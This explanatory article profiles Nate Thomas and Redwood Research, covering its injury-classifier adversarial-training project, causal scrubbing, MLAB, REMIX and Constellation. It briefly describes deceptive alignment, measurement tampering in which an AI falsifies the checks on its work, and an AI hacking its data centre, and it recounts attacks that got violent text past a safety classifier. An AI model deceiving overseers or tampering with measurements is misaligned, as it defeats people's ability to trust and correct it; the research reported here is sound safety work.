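# Nate Thomas as co-founder and chief executive of Redwood Research

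## Who is Nate Thomas, and why did he help to found Redwood Research?

Nate Thomas, a physicist by training, co-founded Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory in Berkeley, California, in 2021 and was its chief executive for the first two years. Redwood researches AI alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Its founders worried most that a future system that was more capable than people and had its own aims could take control from humans. After Redwood, Thomas ran Constellation, a shared workspace that Redwood had created for AI safety organisations. He has since left that job, according to The Org's staff directory profile, *Nate Thomas*.

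Nathaniel "Nate" Thomas has degrees in mathematics, physics and computer science from MIT, Cambridge, Oxford and Stanford, according to *Nate Thomas*, a short biography on Redwood Research's website. His publications cover AI safety, condensed matter physics, quantum gravity and machine learning for predicting the structure of biological molecules. MIT News profiled him as a senior, when he won a Marshall Scholarship to take a master's degree in mathematics at Cambridge. He was majoring in physics and mathematics, and the professor who chaired MIT's scholarships committee thought he would gladly have added computer science if the rules had let him. He had spent one summer working on particle beams at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and another at CERN working on the Higgs boson, which was then still hypothetical. He also worked with the cosmologist Alan Guth to look for evidence that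 parallel universes had collided.

The papers take more detective work, because neither biography gives titles. The clearest match is a neural network for three-dimensional data that Thomas, Kearnes and colleagues (2018), in *Tensor field networks*, designed while the first author, Nathaniel Thomas, was at Stanford. An ordinary network treats a molecule and a rotated copy of it as different objects, so developers usually train it on many rotated copies. Thomas and his co-authors built the rotation into the network instead. If *R* is a rotation, *x* the input and *f* the network, then

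*f*(*Rx*) = *D*(*R*) *f*(*x*),

where *D*(*R*) is the matching rotation of the output. A molecule's energy stays the same when the molecule turns, while the force on one of its atoms turns with it. Mathematicians call this property equivariance. The team obtained it at every layer by making the network's filters out of spherical harmonics, functions on a sphere that change in a known way under rotation.

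The same author's entry in a computer science index, *Nathaniel Thomas*, lists a 2020 paper that applies rotation-equivariant networks to protein complexes, which fits the phrase about biological molecules. The quantum gravity paper is probably *Holographic duality from random tensor networks* (2016), by Hayden, Nezami, Qi, Thomas, Walter and Yang. It concerns toy models of the idea that gravity inside a region of space is equivalent to a quantum theory on the region's boundary. Physicists still cite it, most recently in *Multi-entropy in random tensor networks* (2026).

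The identification is circumstantial. It rests on the name, the university and the subjects, and on the fact that Redwood's Thomas published machine learning papers while earning a doctorate in physics. It would be quite a coincidence if two people shared that history. But author indexes sometimes mix up people with the same name, and the same entry includes a March 2026 paper on language models that search the web, which may well be someone else's.

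### The founding

Neither biography explains why Thomas left physics. The best account of how Redwood began comes from Buck Shlegeris, another co-founder, in conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt on *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Shlegeris recalls that he and some others had been working on a different project, which he does not name. In mid-2021 they dropped it and took up experimental research on alignment. Redwood had "maybe six" people at the start. Shlegeris does not say what part Thomas had in the earlier project or who first proposed the change.

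By October 2021 Redwood Research had ten staff. Thomas was chief executive, Shlegeris was chief technology officer, and Bill Zito was chief operating officer and a software engineer. Thomas sat on the board with two outsiders, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. Christiano had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI and by then ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small group working mostly on theory. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became Redwood's main funder and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Redwood listed the same officers and directors in an early hiring post.

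The field they were entering was tiny. Shlegeris had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older Berkeley organisation, which by his account had more or less given up on its main line of technical research. Some graduate students cared about an AI takeover, but their advisers mostly did not. Redwood was competing for hires with Anthropic, which had just started. Shlegeris wanted Redwood to become the standard place for AI safety researchers to go.

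They proposed to do *applied alignment research* there, which means taking an existing idea for aligning AI systems and trying to make it work in practice. One such idea is amplification, in which people use AI assistance to supervise systems they could not judge alone. Another is transparency, which means finding out what a model is computing inside. Redwood had no active plans to do much theory of its own and intended to collaborate with theorists elsewhere. Its first project, training a language model never to continue a story with an injury, came from Christiano.

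In a public question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2021, Redwood gave a simple account of how companies behave to explain why a separate nonprofit would do this work when the companies had the AI models. By this account, a lab uses an alignment technique if the pressure to do so is greater than the inconvenience. Pressure can come from the lab's leaders, employees, investors, regulators or customers. A technique that works can still be inconvenient if it involves unfamiliar software, more components, or human labellers whom machine learning researchers would rather not deal with.

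Redwood meant to reduce the inconvenience. If its staff had already tried a technique on a small scale and fixed the practical problems, a lab could adopt it easily and perhaps hire the people who knew how to run it. They imagined repeating this every year on the most capable models available, like a fire drill. They most wanted to attempt schemes that looked sound on paper but were so laborious that they doubted an industry lab would bother.

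Redwood's staff acknowledged an obvious limit of the model, which is that a technique that is easy to apply is no use if it does not work on the systems that matter. In the same session they named three ways Redwood could fail. They might run research badly, they might run it well but find that the method was too hard, or their projects might succeed but prove useless because the team had been confused about the alignment problem, which one of them called a big risk.

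Three people who knew the founders' work well thought the bet was a good one, though none was a disinterested judge. Christiano, who was on Redwood's board, described the team as "unusually focused on finding problems that are relevant to alignment" and saw a good chance that it would significantly increase the amount of useful applied work over the next five to ten years. Ajeya Cotra, who advised on the research and worked as a researcher at Redwood's main funder, Open Philanthropy, vouched for the team's competence in software engineering and in managing engineers. Nate Soares, who ran Shlegeris's former employer, MIRI, credited the team with "the virtue of practice, and no small amount of competence" and ranked Redwood among the very best places for alignment research that uses machine learning. Redwood had published very little by then, so they were judging its promise.

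### The case for an institution

Thomas explained his reasoning most clearly in a long answer at the October session. Someone had asked what it would take for alignment research motivated by existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) to employ a thousand machine learning researchers and engineers. Thomas thought the field was held back by a shortage of tractable projects that seemed likely to help, of institutions that made it easy to work together, and of people who would work on the problem if they had somewhere to do it.

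Thomas was counting on theoretical research to supply projects. If researchers such as Christiano's group produced more concrete schemes for aligning superhuman AI, engineers could build and test the parts. He tentatively rejected the objection that the field had to wait for better models. He guessed that researchers had done less than half of the alignment work possible with the models of 2021. He thought ten or more of the remaining projects could be as valuable as two well-known studies that used people's judgements as the training signal, one on reinforcement learning and the other on summarising text.

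Shlegeris now describes 2021 as a "glorious, optimistic time" when Redwood thought ARC might have a good theoretical solution within months, which he says did not happen. This matters for Thomas's argument because he planned for Redwood to first collect theoretically motivated project ideas from researchers across the field, then hire people to carry them out and supply the management and operations.

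Redwood existed to address a shortage of institutions for alignment research. Thomas distinguished five kinds of place where alignment researchers could work: organisations devoted to alignment, industry labs, universities, independent work, and government agencies, though he knew of no such agencies at the time. He favoured dedicated organisations for their focus. He thought it was hard for anyone to keep working on the problems most likely to be central to alignment, and he was not sure how to do it at all in some institutions. He drew on the start-up investor Paul Graham's advice that focus is the most important thing for a young company. A dedicated organisation could also choose to spend money and add staff specifically for alignment work.

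Thomas acknowledged that alignment researchers might do worse research without daily contact with the best people in machine learning, including those with no interest in alignment. They might also need the latest technology, which could mean developing it in-house. Both considerations favour industry labs, which he called a reasonable bet, with less variance than dedicated organisations but also less upside. He was somewhat less keen on universities, independent work and government, and said he was fairly uncertain. He was also unsure what share of a dedicated organisation's technical staff had to care about existential risk, and thought it could be 10% or 90%.

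Much of the argument depends on Thomas's estimate that about 100 people were doing this research in 2021, and that another 30 to 100 would start if the right institutions existed. If he was right, a few good employers could have nearly doubled the field without persuading anyone new that the problem was real.

He also guessed at a good and achievable way to distribute a thousand people, though he called this wild speculation. The table compares that guess with his estimate for 2021 and with a list of technical AI safety organisations from September 2025, sorted here into his five kinds.

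| Kind of institution | Thomas's estimate, 2021 | His guess at a good thousand | Listed staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment-focused organisations | 30 | 500 | about 350 |
| Industry labs | 30 | 300 | about 90 |
| Universities | 30 | 100 | about 130 |
| Independent researchers | 10 | 50 | almost none |
| Government agencies | 0 | 50 | about 50 |

The 2025 list totals about 620 full-time technical staff, so the field still had fewer than a thousand technical researchers four years after Thomas answered. Adding the roughly 500 people in AI policy and governance would bring the total above a thousand, but the question was about researchers and engineers. The list's compiler found that technical staff had grown by about 21% a year. At that rate, their number would pass a thousand in early 2028.

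Thomas was fairly accurate about how the field's staff would be distributed. He wanted half of them in dedicated organisations, and by this count a little over half are. Government went from no staff to about 50, nearly all at the UK's AI Security Institute. He had guessed the same number, but for a larger field. He was furthest off on industry, which has about 15% of the staff rather than the 30% he had guessed.

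That miss may partly reflect errors in the count. The compiler estimated staff from organisations' websites and counted only 40 people at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that his own group had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the method overlooks people who do safety work without calling it that. A list of organisations also misses most independent researchers. The figure of 350 is generous too, because it includes training programmes and for-profit start-ups and counts one organisation twice. Headcounts can only show where people went, and cannot settle Thomas's claim that dedicated organisations do better alignment research than the labs.

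The shortage of willing beginners, one of three that Thomas identified, has ended. Fellowship programmes for newcomers expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of people in the whole technical field a year earlier. But employers now struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise these newcomers, and experienced people to run operations. Thomas had said Redwood would provide this kind of "managerial and operational support".

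## What did Redwood's research find while he was chief executive?

Redwood finished two large research projects while Thomas was chief executive, and neither went as its staff had hoped. In one, they could not build a language-model filter that withstood deliberate attack. In the other, they devised a test for explanations of how neural networks work, and explanations that they and others had believed scored poorly on it. Thomas was a co-author on both projects, but apart from one attack on the filter, it is unclear which parts of the research he did himself.

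### The injury classifier

Paul Christiano, who proposed the filter project, divides the alignment problem into two parts. The first is that people may be unable to tell whether an AI system's action is good. The second is that even when they can tell, checking every action may be too slow, and a single bad action could be irreversible. Redwood set out to study the danger of a single bad action.

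In Redwood's version, an injury in a story represented a catastrophe. When Redwood Research presented the results in May 2022, its staff said they had wanted the simplest and clearest task that still needed human judges. No program can reliably check whether a sentence describes an injury. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that with an automatic checker they might have been tempted to use it far more often than would be possible in reality. The human judges needed rules about what counted as an injury. They had to ask about vampires and the Terminator, because damage to robots and skeletons did not count.

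Christiano pointed out a flaw in the analogy between the classifier and the AI system he worries about. The classifier fails by accident, whereas that system would behave well until it had a chance to do harm. He guessed that this made the project about half as useful, rather than a hundredth.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used two language models. A generator read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A classifier then scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury, from 0 to 1. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator tried again.

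The team also paid people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, because a classifier that rejected everything would be safe but useless. They found that the classifier could be strict with little loss of quality. With the threshold at about 0.002, the system discarded more than half of the generator's proposals, yet raters still preferred the filtered sentence about 49% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality.

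The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds and trained a new one after each. In the first round, contractors wrote snippets that contained an injury, watched the score as they typed, and submitted any that scored below 0.05. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful snippets, and people checked the paraphrases that the classifier had missed. In the third, contractors rewrote existing snippets with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score.

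The table gives the average time contractors needed to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the editing tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the editing tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the work needed to break the classifier. The failures also became subtler. In small samples, the worst failure before training mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst afterwards only implied that a character's father had died. But a contractor with the tool could still find a failure in under half an hour. One reader of the May account had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and doubted that a doubling counted as substantial.

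Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary inputs. The team collected 100,033 fresh snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the injuries, a failure rate of about 0.08%. Both were quite reliable, mostly because of the strict threshold, which the team could have used without adversarial training.

### The correction

Ziegler, Lawrence Chan and Thomas wrote the May 2022 account, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Adversarial Training* page. They presented the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and pursues other aims later. They also reported that the editing tool cut the cost of finding a failure from $10,000 to $8, but the $10,000 was the cost of labelling random snippets until a failure turned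 up. Another reader objected that contractors without the tool would also do far better than that. When the team compared contractors with and without the tool, those using it were between 1.5 and 1.7 times as fast.

In September the Redwood team published a correction, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. They said the tone of the May account was too positive and regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had accomplished. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random inputs or eliminated blatant failures.

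After the paper came out, Thomas spent about 40 minutes with the editing tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, before snapping something about patrol vehicles and personal watercraft. The classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through.

The team had several explanations. They had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so the contractors wrote borderline cases and the classifier never trained on blatant ones. They had also retrained the classifier only once while the contractors were using the editing tool, so the contractors could repeat the same tricks. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style.

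The team also doubted their choice of task, because a small model can miss an injury just by misunderstanding the sentence. A bigger model would have done better without teaching anyone much about alignment. They thought they should have chosen a kind of failure that takes skill to commit, since the catastrophes they feared, such as an AI system hacking the data centre it runs in, require great skill. They also thought their own poor choices might explain the result, so they did not think they had shown that adversarial training fails.

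On Redwood Research's podcast, Shlegeris attributed the overstatement to pressure to look strong and competent while Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff. He now regrets giving in to that pressure. He was not much involved in the write-up, and it is unclear who set its tone. He remembers Holden Karnofsky, who sat on Redwood's board, as the most helpful of the people who complained.

### Was the failure predictable?

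In March 2023, critics on the Effective Altruism Forum called the project's failure "wholly unsurprising" in a long critique of Redwood. Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial inputs, with little success. On a standard image recognition benchmark, the best-defended model was right less than half the time when an attacker made barely perceptible changes to the picture. Redwood had taken on a harder problem by allowing its attackers to write anything. The critics thought Redwood could have saved considerable time and money by reading the literature more thoroughly and talking to specialists.

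Thomas replied that the team had reviewed the literature at the start, including the papers the critics cited, and had discussed the plan with experts. He agreed that they had made important mistakes but denied that they had misunderstood the state of the field. In another comment he compared Redwood's classifier with a sentiment classifier that Meta had hardened in a similar way. He had beaten Meta's by hand in about ten minutes but had needed the editing tool to beat Redwood's. This is only one person's experience with two models for different tasks, though it fits the contractors' times.

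Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley who had advised Redwood, defended the choice of problem but criticised the execution. He argued that after any ambitious project fails, someone can explain convincingly why it was bound to fail. People had advised him against many of his own most successful projects for the same reason. He thought Redwood's mistake was to combine two hard problems, defending against unrestricted attacks and working with a kind of failure that only people could recognise. In his view the team, which cared mainly about the attacks, should have started with the simplest possible case.

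Redwood did try simpler tasks after the paper, with Steinhardt's advice, but gave up after several months. He thought one or two months should have been enough to decide. He also conceded that the team lost some of that time because they did not know the literature well, and that they were once stuck for weeks on a version of a standard problem. This supports the critics' advice about reading, but not their claim that the outcome was obvious. The critics agreed that the problem had been worth choosing, so the remaining disagreement was mainly about how much preparation the team should have done.

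### Causal scrubbing

By late 2021 Redwood's leaders believed the filter project had gone well, a judgement Shlegeris now considers premature. They assigned some staff to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Anthropic had shared some unpublished work on the subject, Christiano thought it was a reasonable direction, and Shlegeris thought it would suit his mathematical strengths.

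The best-known result was "Interpretability in the Wild", a study by Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy, Alexandre Variengien and others. They looked for the parts of GPT-2, a small language model, that work together to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name. Such a group of parts is called a circuit, and Shlegeris had urged them to find a bigger one than anyone had found before. The March 2023 critics considered this the best of Redwood's published research. Thomas disagreed, calling causal scrubbing Redwood's most significant output so far and substantially more important than "Interpretability in the Wild".

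Causal scrubbing is a way to check whether an explanation of a network is right. Researchers had mostly checked their explanations with whatever experiment seemed suitable, which made the explanations hard to compare. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed a single procedure that gives every explanation a score. Thomas is one of its eight authors, who are listed alphabetically, and Shlegeris says that he himself led the work.

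Suppose a network reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher believes that part A of the network checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the answers, and part C is irrelevant. The test goes like this:

1. Write the explanation down as a simple calculation, and match each step to the part of the network that is supposed to perform it.
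2. Replace the activity of each part that matters with its activity on another input that should give the same answer at that step. If the input is 5, 6, 7, the activity of part A can come from 8, 0, 4, because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. Replace the activity of the irrelevant parts with their activity on an input chosen at random.
4. Make all these swaps together, working back from the output, and measure how well the network still performs.

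If the explanation is right, replacing the activity of the supposedly irrelevant parts with activity from another input should not hurt the network's performance. An older method set those parts to zero. Redwood's team objected that this can put a network into a state it never normally reaches, so it may perform badly for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Activity borrowed from another input looks normal but carries no information about the current one.

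The score depends on the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Let *L*(model) be the loss of the untouched network, *L*(scrubbed) the loss after the swaps, and *L*(random) the loss when the network's outputs are paired with the wrong inputs' correct answers. Then

share of loss recovered = [*L*(random) − *L*(scrubbed)] / [*L*(random) − *L*(model)].

In an invented example, if the untouched network has a loss of 0.2, random pairing gives 2.2 and the scrubbed network has 0.7, the share recovered is (2.2 − 0.7) / (2.2 − 0.2) = 1.5 / 2.0, or 75%. The result can be negative or greater than 100%, so it is not a true share.

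The team first tried this on a small network trained to tell whether a string of brackets was balanced. They believed the network relied mainly on three attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Two heads checked that the string began with an opening bracket and had as many opening as closing brackets. The third checked that no bracket closed before it had opened. When the team also specified how the first two heads got their information, the explanation recovered 88% of the loss. Specifying this for the third head instead gave 84%, and for all three gave 72%. A more detailed explanation permits more swaps, so any errors in it lower the recovered loss more.

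They then tested an explanation of induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "Nate Thomas" has appeared in a text and "Nate" comes up again, the model predicts "Thomas". In the simple explanation, one attention head records which word came before each word, and another uses this to find what followed "Nate" last time. This explanation recovered only 35%. The team raised the figure to 86% by letting information flow along more paths, for example by allowing the model to match three consecutive words or word fragments instead of one.

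A high score does not prove that an explanation is right. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one the network uses. It can also favour an incomplete explanation. Some networks contain parts that suppress a rule of thumb where it would give the wrong answer. On examples where the rule works, an explanation that ignores those parts looks better than it is.

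### The turn away from interpretability

The scores shook Shlegeris and Greenblatt because they had believed the explanations. Greenblatt felt that the published literature had led them to overestimate how well researchers understood these models. Causal scrubbing also gave what Shlegeris called mediocre results for the circuit in "Interpretability in the Wild", Redwood's own showpiece.

A few months after publication, Shlegeris admitted that he no longer knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but he could not tell whether explanations with the lower scores Redwood was getting were good enough for alignment work or practically worthless.

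Greenblatt had meanwhile reached a similar conclusion through separate research, most of which he never published. He studied how small language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked the question because this choice accounts for a relatively large part of such a model's loss. He thought other researchers tended to pick behaviour that was easy to explain, then find one mechanism behind it without asking how much of the behaviour that mechanism accounted for.

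Greenblatt rewrote the models as sums of terms. The simplest terms captured how individual words affected the prediction, and the more complicated ones captured how words acted in combination. He also read a lot of web text to see what activated each term. He found a huge number of small rules, such as giving a word slightly more weight if it had a capital letter, along with further corrections. He saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's predictions other than training another model. The work is unpublished, so nobody else can check it, and Greenblatt cautions that the findings may not fully carry over to larger models.

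Shlegeris says he changed his mind in about December 2022, during a week's holiday from REMIX, Redwood's interpretability training programme. He remembers walking around the empty classroom and wondering whether the field deserved so much of Redwood's effort. Greenblatt was already pessimistic before the programme began. They tried to list problems that nobody could solve without looking inside a model, and for most of those problems the best first project did not involve explanations that people could understand.

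Shlegeris later described causal scrubbing's core contribution as negative results, and was glad that they had persuaded Redwood to stop. This makes Thomas's high opinion of the work in spring 2023 less surprising, but he did not explain his ranking, so it is hard to know whether he valued it for the same reason.

In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for tasks on which access to a model's internals would clearly work better than studying its behaviour alone. This work led to a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering, in which an AI system interferes with the measurements people use to judge its work so that bad results look good. Suitable test cases took a long time to find, the available models were weak, and simple detection methods worked best, though Greenblatt still thinks the idea was sound. Shlegeris estimates that a study of weak-to-strong generalisation, which had a similar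 aim and simpler methods, attracted about a thousand times as much attention.

### What they think of it now

In the podcast, released in January 2026, Shlegeris said the injury project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly". He thought it had been far-sighted in some ways, because AI companies now use people and models to attack the classifiers that guard their chatbots, much as Redwood's contractors did. But the project does not seem to have influenced those companies. When he asked Ethan Perez whether the paper had helped with Anthropic's work on such classifiers, Perez said it had not had much influence. Shlegeris wishes Redwood had assumed its first paper would be bad and picked a project that took one month.

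He was harsher about interpretability, and thought Redwood should not have done it. Given that it did, he would rather have run many quick experiments and reported whatever was interesting, like a biologist with the first microscope. Greenblatt blamed poor judgement about how to run research, such as when to give up on a method. He also wondered whether Redwood had since become too wary of ambitious projects.

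Shlegeris still considers causal scrubbing a solid intellectual contribution, but says few people have built on it. It is a nuisance to implement, and it makes researchers' explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that it had been useful on very small models, and that explanations of networks trained to do modular arithmetic had held up quite well. Others have kept working on the underlying question. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal tests to six published circuits.

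## What were Constellation, MLAB and REMIX, and what came of them?

Alongside its own research, Redwood ran Constellation, an office for other AI safety organisations, and two teaching programmes for newcomers to the field. The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) was an intensive engineering course. In the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), junior researchers worked on interpretability for a month or more. Only Constellation lasted, and Thomas went on to run it.

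### An office for other organisations

Redwood created Constellation so that people at separate organisations could share knowledge and work together. Redwood called these organisations longtermist, meaning that they cared especially about humanity's long-run future. Early users included the Alignment Research Center, MIRI and Open Philanthropy. Constellation was open by November 2021, but it is unclear exactly when it opened or whose idea it was. In an early round of hiring, Redwood advertised for an operations manager, a member experience manager and a sous chef.

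The argument for an office is that people who see each other all year can build trust and keep a conversation going, whereas a conference ends after a few days. Constellation still makes this argument in its profile on the jobs site The Impact Job, titled *Constellation Institute*. The argument also fits Thomas's view that alignment research lacked institutions that made collaboration easy.

By early 2023, Constellation occupied about 30,000 square feet, and some staff from OpenAI and the Centre for Effective Altruism worked there too. Open Philanthropy also paid Redwood for use of the space.

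The critics who attacked Redwood's research in March 2023 reported that more than ten people, five of them members, had felt pressure at Constellation to conform or defer to others, for example in conversations over lunch. They also reported that between five and ten people, two or three of them members, felt that others saw them more as potential dates than as colleagues, at Constellation and elsewhere. The critics thought these problems were worse at Constellation than at similar offices, such as Open Philanthropy's.

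These accounts were anonymous and second-hand, and the critics conceded that the ones about atmosphere were vague. They withdrew one complaint after the person who made it explained that the incident had happened elsewhere. Redwood told the critics privately that it disagreed with a related charge, that its leaders did not see work culture or diversity as a priority. It is unclear whether Thomas ever answered the complaints about Constellation itself. A dozen or so impressions cannot show how common the problem was, but if people did hesitate to disagree over lunch, that would have defeated much of the office's purpose.

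A visiting physicist describes a much better experience in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, from December 2025. The physicist sat at different tables to meet as many people as possible and found the conversation wonderfully open. But this was more than two years later, and a guest staying two weeks has less reason to feel pressure to conform.

### MLAB

Shlegeris modelled MLAB on App Academy, a coding bootcamp he had attended at 19. On the podcast with Greenblatt, he remembers older classmates who had failed at one career and were desperate to start another, including a wedding photographer from Minnesota who worried about feeding his family. They programmed most of the day, with someone always nearby to help when they got stuck. He wanted to recreate this for machine learning.

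He designed the first curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of App Academy. Greenblatt, who had not yet joined Redwood's research, agreed to write some of the material and help teach it. In November 2021, Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, invited applications in *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*. They offered about 20 people places at Constellation from 3 to 22 January 2022, with all expenses paid, and 28 took part.

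*Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (2022), by Shlegeris and Max Nadeau, announced that Redwood had scheduled the second round for 15 August to 2 September 2022, with room for about 40 participants. On the podcast, Shlegeris recalls a single bootcamp in December 2021 with 40 participants "or something", but he was speaking more than three years later and was probably remembering the two rounds as one.

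Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, on top of lectures and reading. In the first week they built an image recognition network layer by layer and wrote a small version of PyTorch, a standard software library for training neural networks. In the second they wrote their own versions of two language models, BERT and GPT-2, and loaded the original models' trained parameters into them. In the third they learned to split a large model across several processors and to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. They practised interpretability throughout and could stay a fourth week to do a project.

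Some participants were surprised that so little of the course was about alignment. Shlegeris thought that alignment research on real models took basically the same skills as understanding those models in general, so the course might as well teach those skills directly. He also preferred to have people build many small things rather than read papers or reproduce them in full, because they would find out sooner whether they had understood.

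When Redwood asked participants in the second round how likely they were to recommend MLAB, the average answer was 9.2 out of 10. Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first round. About two-thirds of the first-round participants were students who could not start a job immediately, so the three it hired were among about nine who could.

Shlegeris wanted some people to join Redwood, some to do good safety research elsewhere, and others to do useful work of a different kind, and he cared about these aims roughly equally. His example of the third is Beth Barnes, who leads METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. He says about 70% of the motivation was to help people who already wanted to work on AI safety get jobs and do them better, and the rest was to win over people who might not have wanted to.

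Shlegeris thinks that many participants, perhaps most, now work on AI safety, but he concedes that a lot of them would have done so anyway. He is almost certainly right, because the organisers strongly favoured applicants who already wanted to work on alignment or on other causes within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. MLAB made a difference for these people only if it made them better researchers or got them a job sooner, and its high ratings don't show whether it did. One participant, a young trader, does seem to have changed careers because of MLAB. He warned the organisers that he was very unlikely to give up his salary, but he now does safety work at an AI company.

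Other groups reused the course. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub in England, for example, advertised a two-week version in *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)*, with a curriculum based on MLAB's.

### REMIX

REMIX took place in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23. Redwood Research advertised for 30 to 50 people who could come for at least a month, mostly in December, January or both. It offered to pay them and did not require experience in interpretability.

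The first week was much like MLAB. Participants were to learn Redwood's software for altering a network's internal activity, then reproduce some of Redwood's recent findings. After that, small groups would each try to explain some behaviour of a language model, probably the smallest version of GPT-2. A Redwood researcher described this kind of work as repeatedly guessing what one part of the model does, testing the guess, and finding it only partly right.

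Redwood planned to make participants run causal scrubbing, its test for such explanations, on all their serious results. Its staff thought this would make a large group workable. They had expected that, without a common standard of evidence, so many people working in parallel would produce results that were unreliable and slow to review.

Redwood wanted REMIX to produce discoveries and possible hires, and to give it practice at running a big collaborative project in case the field needed one. Shlegeris told applicants that he guessed the research would be worthwhile, but that Redwood had decided to run the programme partly for "more boring" benefits such as training. He also told them that Redwood had picked behaviours that were unusually easy to explain, and that the messy mechanism behind "is" and "was" was probably more typical.

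The March 2023 critics thought Redwood had expanded this work too fast. They had gathered from conversations that many REMIX projects had too little mentoring and failed in predictable, avoidable ways. They also understood that Redwood would drop the research within six months, and asked whether the programme had been justified even on optimistic assumptions.

The complaint about mentoring is plausible, though it rests on private conversations. Redwood had only 10 to 15 researchers of its own in this period, and planned to have some participants arrive early, learn its tools, and then lead teams and advise the others. As for the timing, Redwood seems to have believed in the work when it recruited for it, and had published the main reasons for doubt. But people who came to learn its method finished just as its staff were losing faith in it. At least one participant loved the program anyway,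 and wrote afterwards that the month had shown how life could be "an order of magnitude better".

It is unclear who designed REMIX, though Shlegeris gave talks to the participants. Thomas's page on a mirror of LessWrong lists the REMIX announcement among his posts. His name is on neither of the MLAB announcements. Shlegeris signed the first with Oliver Habryka of Lightcone and the second with Nadeau. As chief executive, Thomas was ultimately responsible for all of this, but it is hard to say what he did beyond helping to recruit for REMIX.

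In October 2023, Constellation, which had helped run MLAB and REMIX, counted over 15 of their alumni working on AI safety at seven organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood. The two rounds of MLAB and REMIX had room for about 100 people in total, so this is roughly one in seven. The count is a minimum, because it leaves out alumni at other organisations and many participants were still students when they took part.

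### Constellation on its own

Constellation became a separate nonprofit in 2023. According to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, Redwood handed over the programme with about $4.3 million in assets, including a grant reserved for Constellation. That was most of the new organisation's $6 million revenue for the year, and another $1.1 million came from service fees. It had 13 employees. It has since renamed itself Constellation Institute and calls its research centre "Constellation".

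Neither organisation says when Thomas took over as Constellation's chief executive, but he probably joined its payroll around September 2023. Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc*, which draws on tax filings, puts his pay at about $91,000 for 2023 and $275,000 for 2024. If he earned at the same rate in both years, the 2023 figure covers about four months.

He later left the job. The filings still list him as a paid officer in 2024, but by December 2026 Constellation's staff page did not mention him and named Nicole Ross as interim chief executive. Ross had led the team that brings people in the field together, and had earlier worked at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Neither the staff page nor the available tax data gives a date or a reason for the change, and someone else may have held the job between Thomas and Ross. The Org lists Thomas as "Founder & Advisor",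 so he seems to have kept some connection.

Constellation launched two programmes of its own soon after the split. Thomas announced them in October 2023 in *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship*, written with Alexandra Bates and two people who used forum names. About 20 visiting researchers would bring their own projects to the office for eight weeks. About 20 Astra fellows would spend around three months on research with experienced advisers, including Shlegeris and Ajeya Cotra. Astra was designed around the senior guidance that REMIX had reportedly lacked, though not necessarily in response to the criticism of REMIX.

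Constellation has grown a lot since then. Its revenue reached $12.6 million in 2024, and it listed 33 staff in December 2026. The visiting physicist heard that 15 to 20 organisations worked there in late 2025, some of them very small. Constellation's undated profile on the jobs site puts the number of people using the space at over 200 a week, and an advert for the 2026 Astra fellowship, reproduced by Granted AI, puts it at over 300.

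Astra now lasts five months and pays fellows $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for computing if they do experiments. Constellation's *Programs* also describes an incubator that gives founders of new organisations four months of funding, and a three-month residency for generalists. Constellation's staff also support fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI, and arrange visits for senior decision-makers to learn about the risks of AI.

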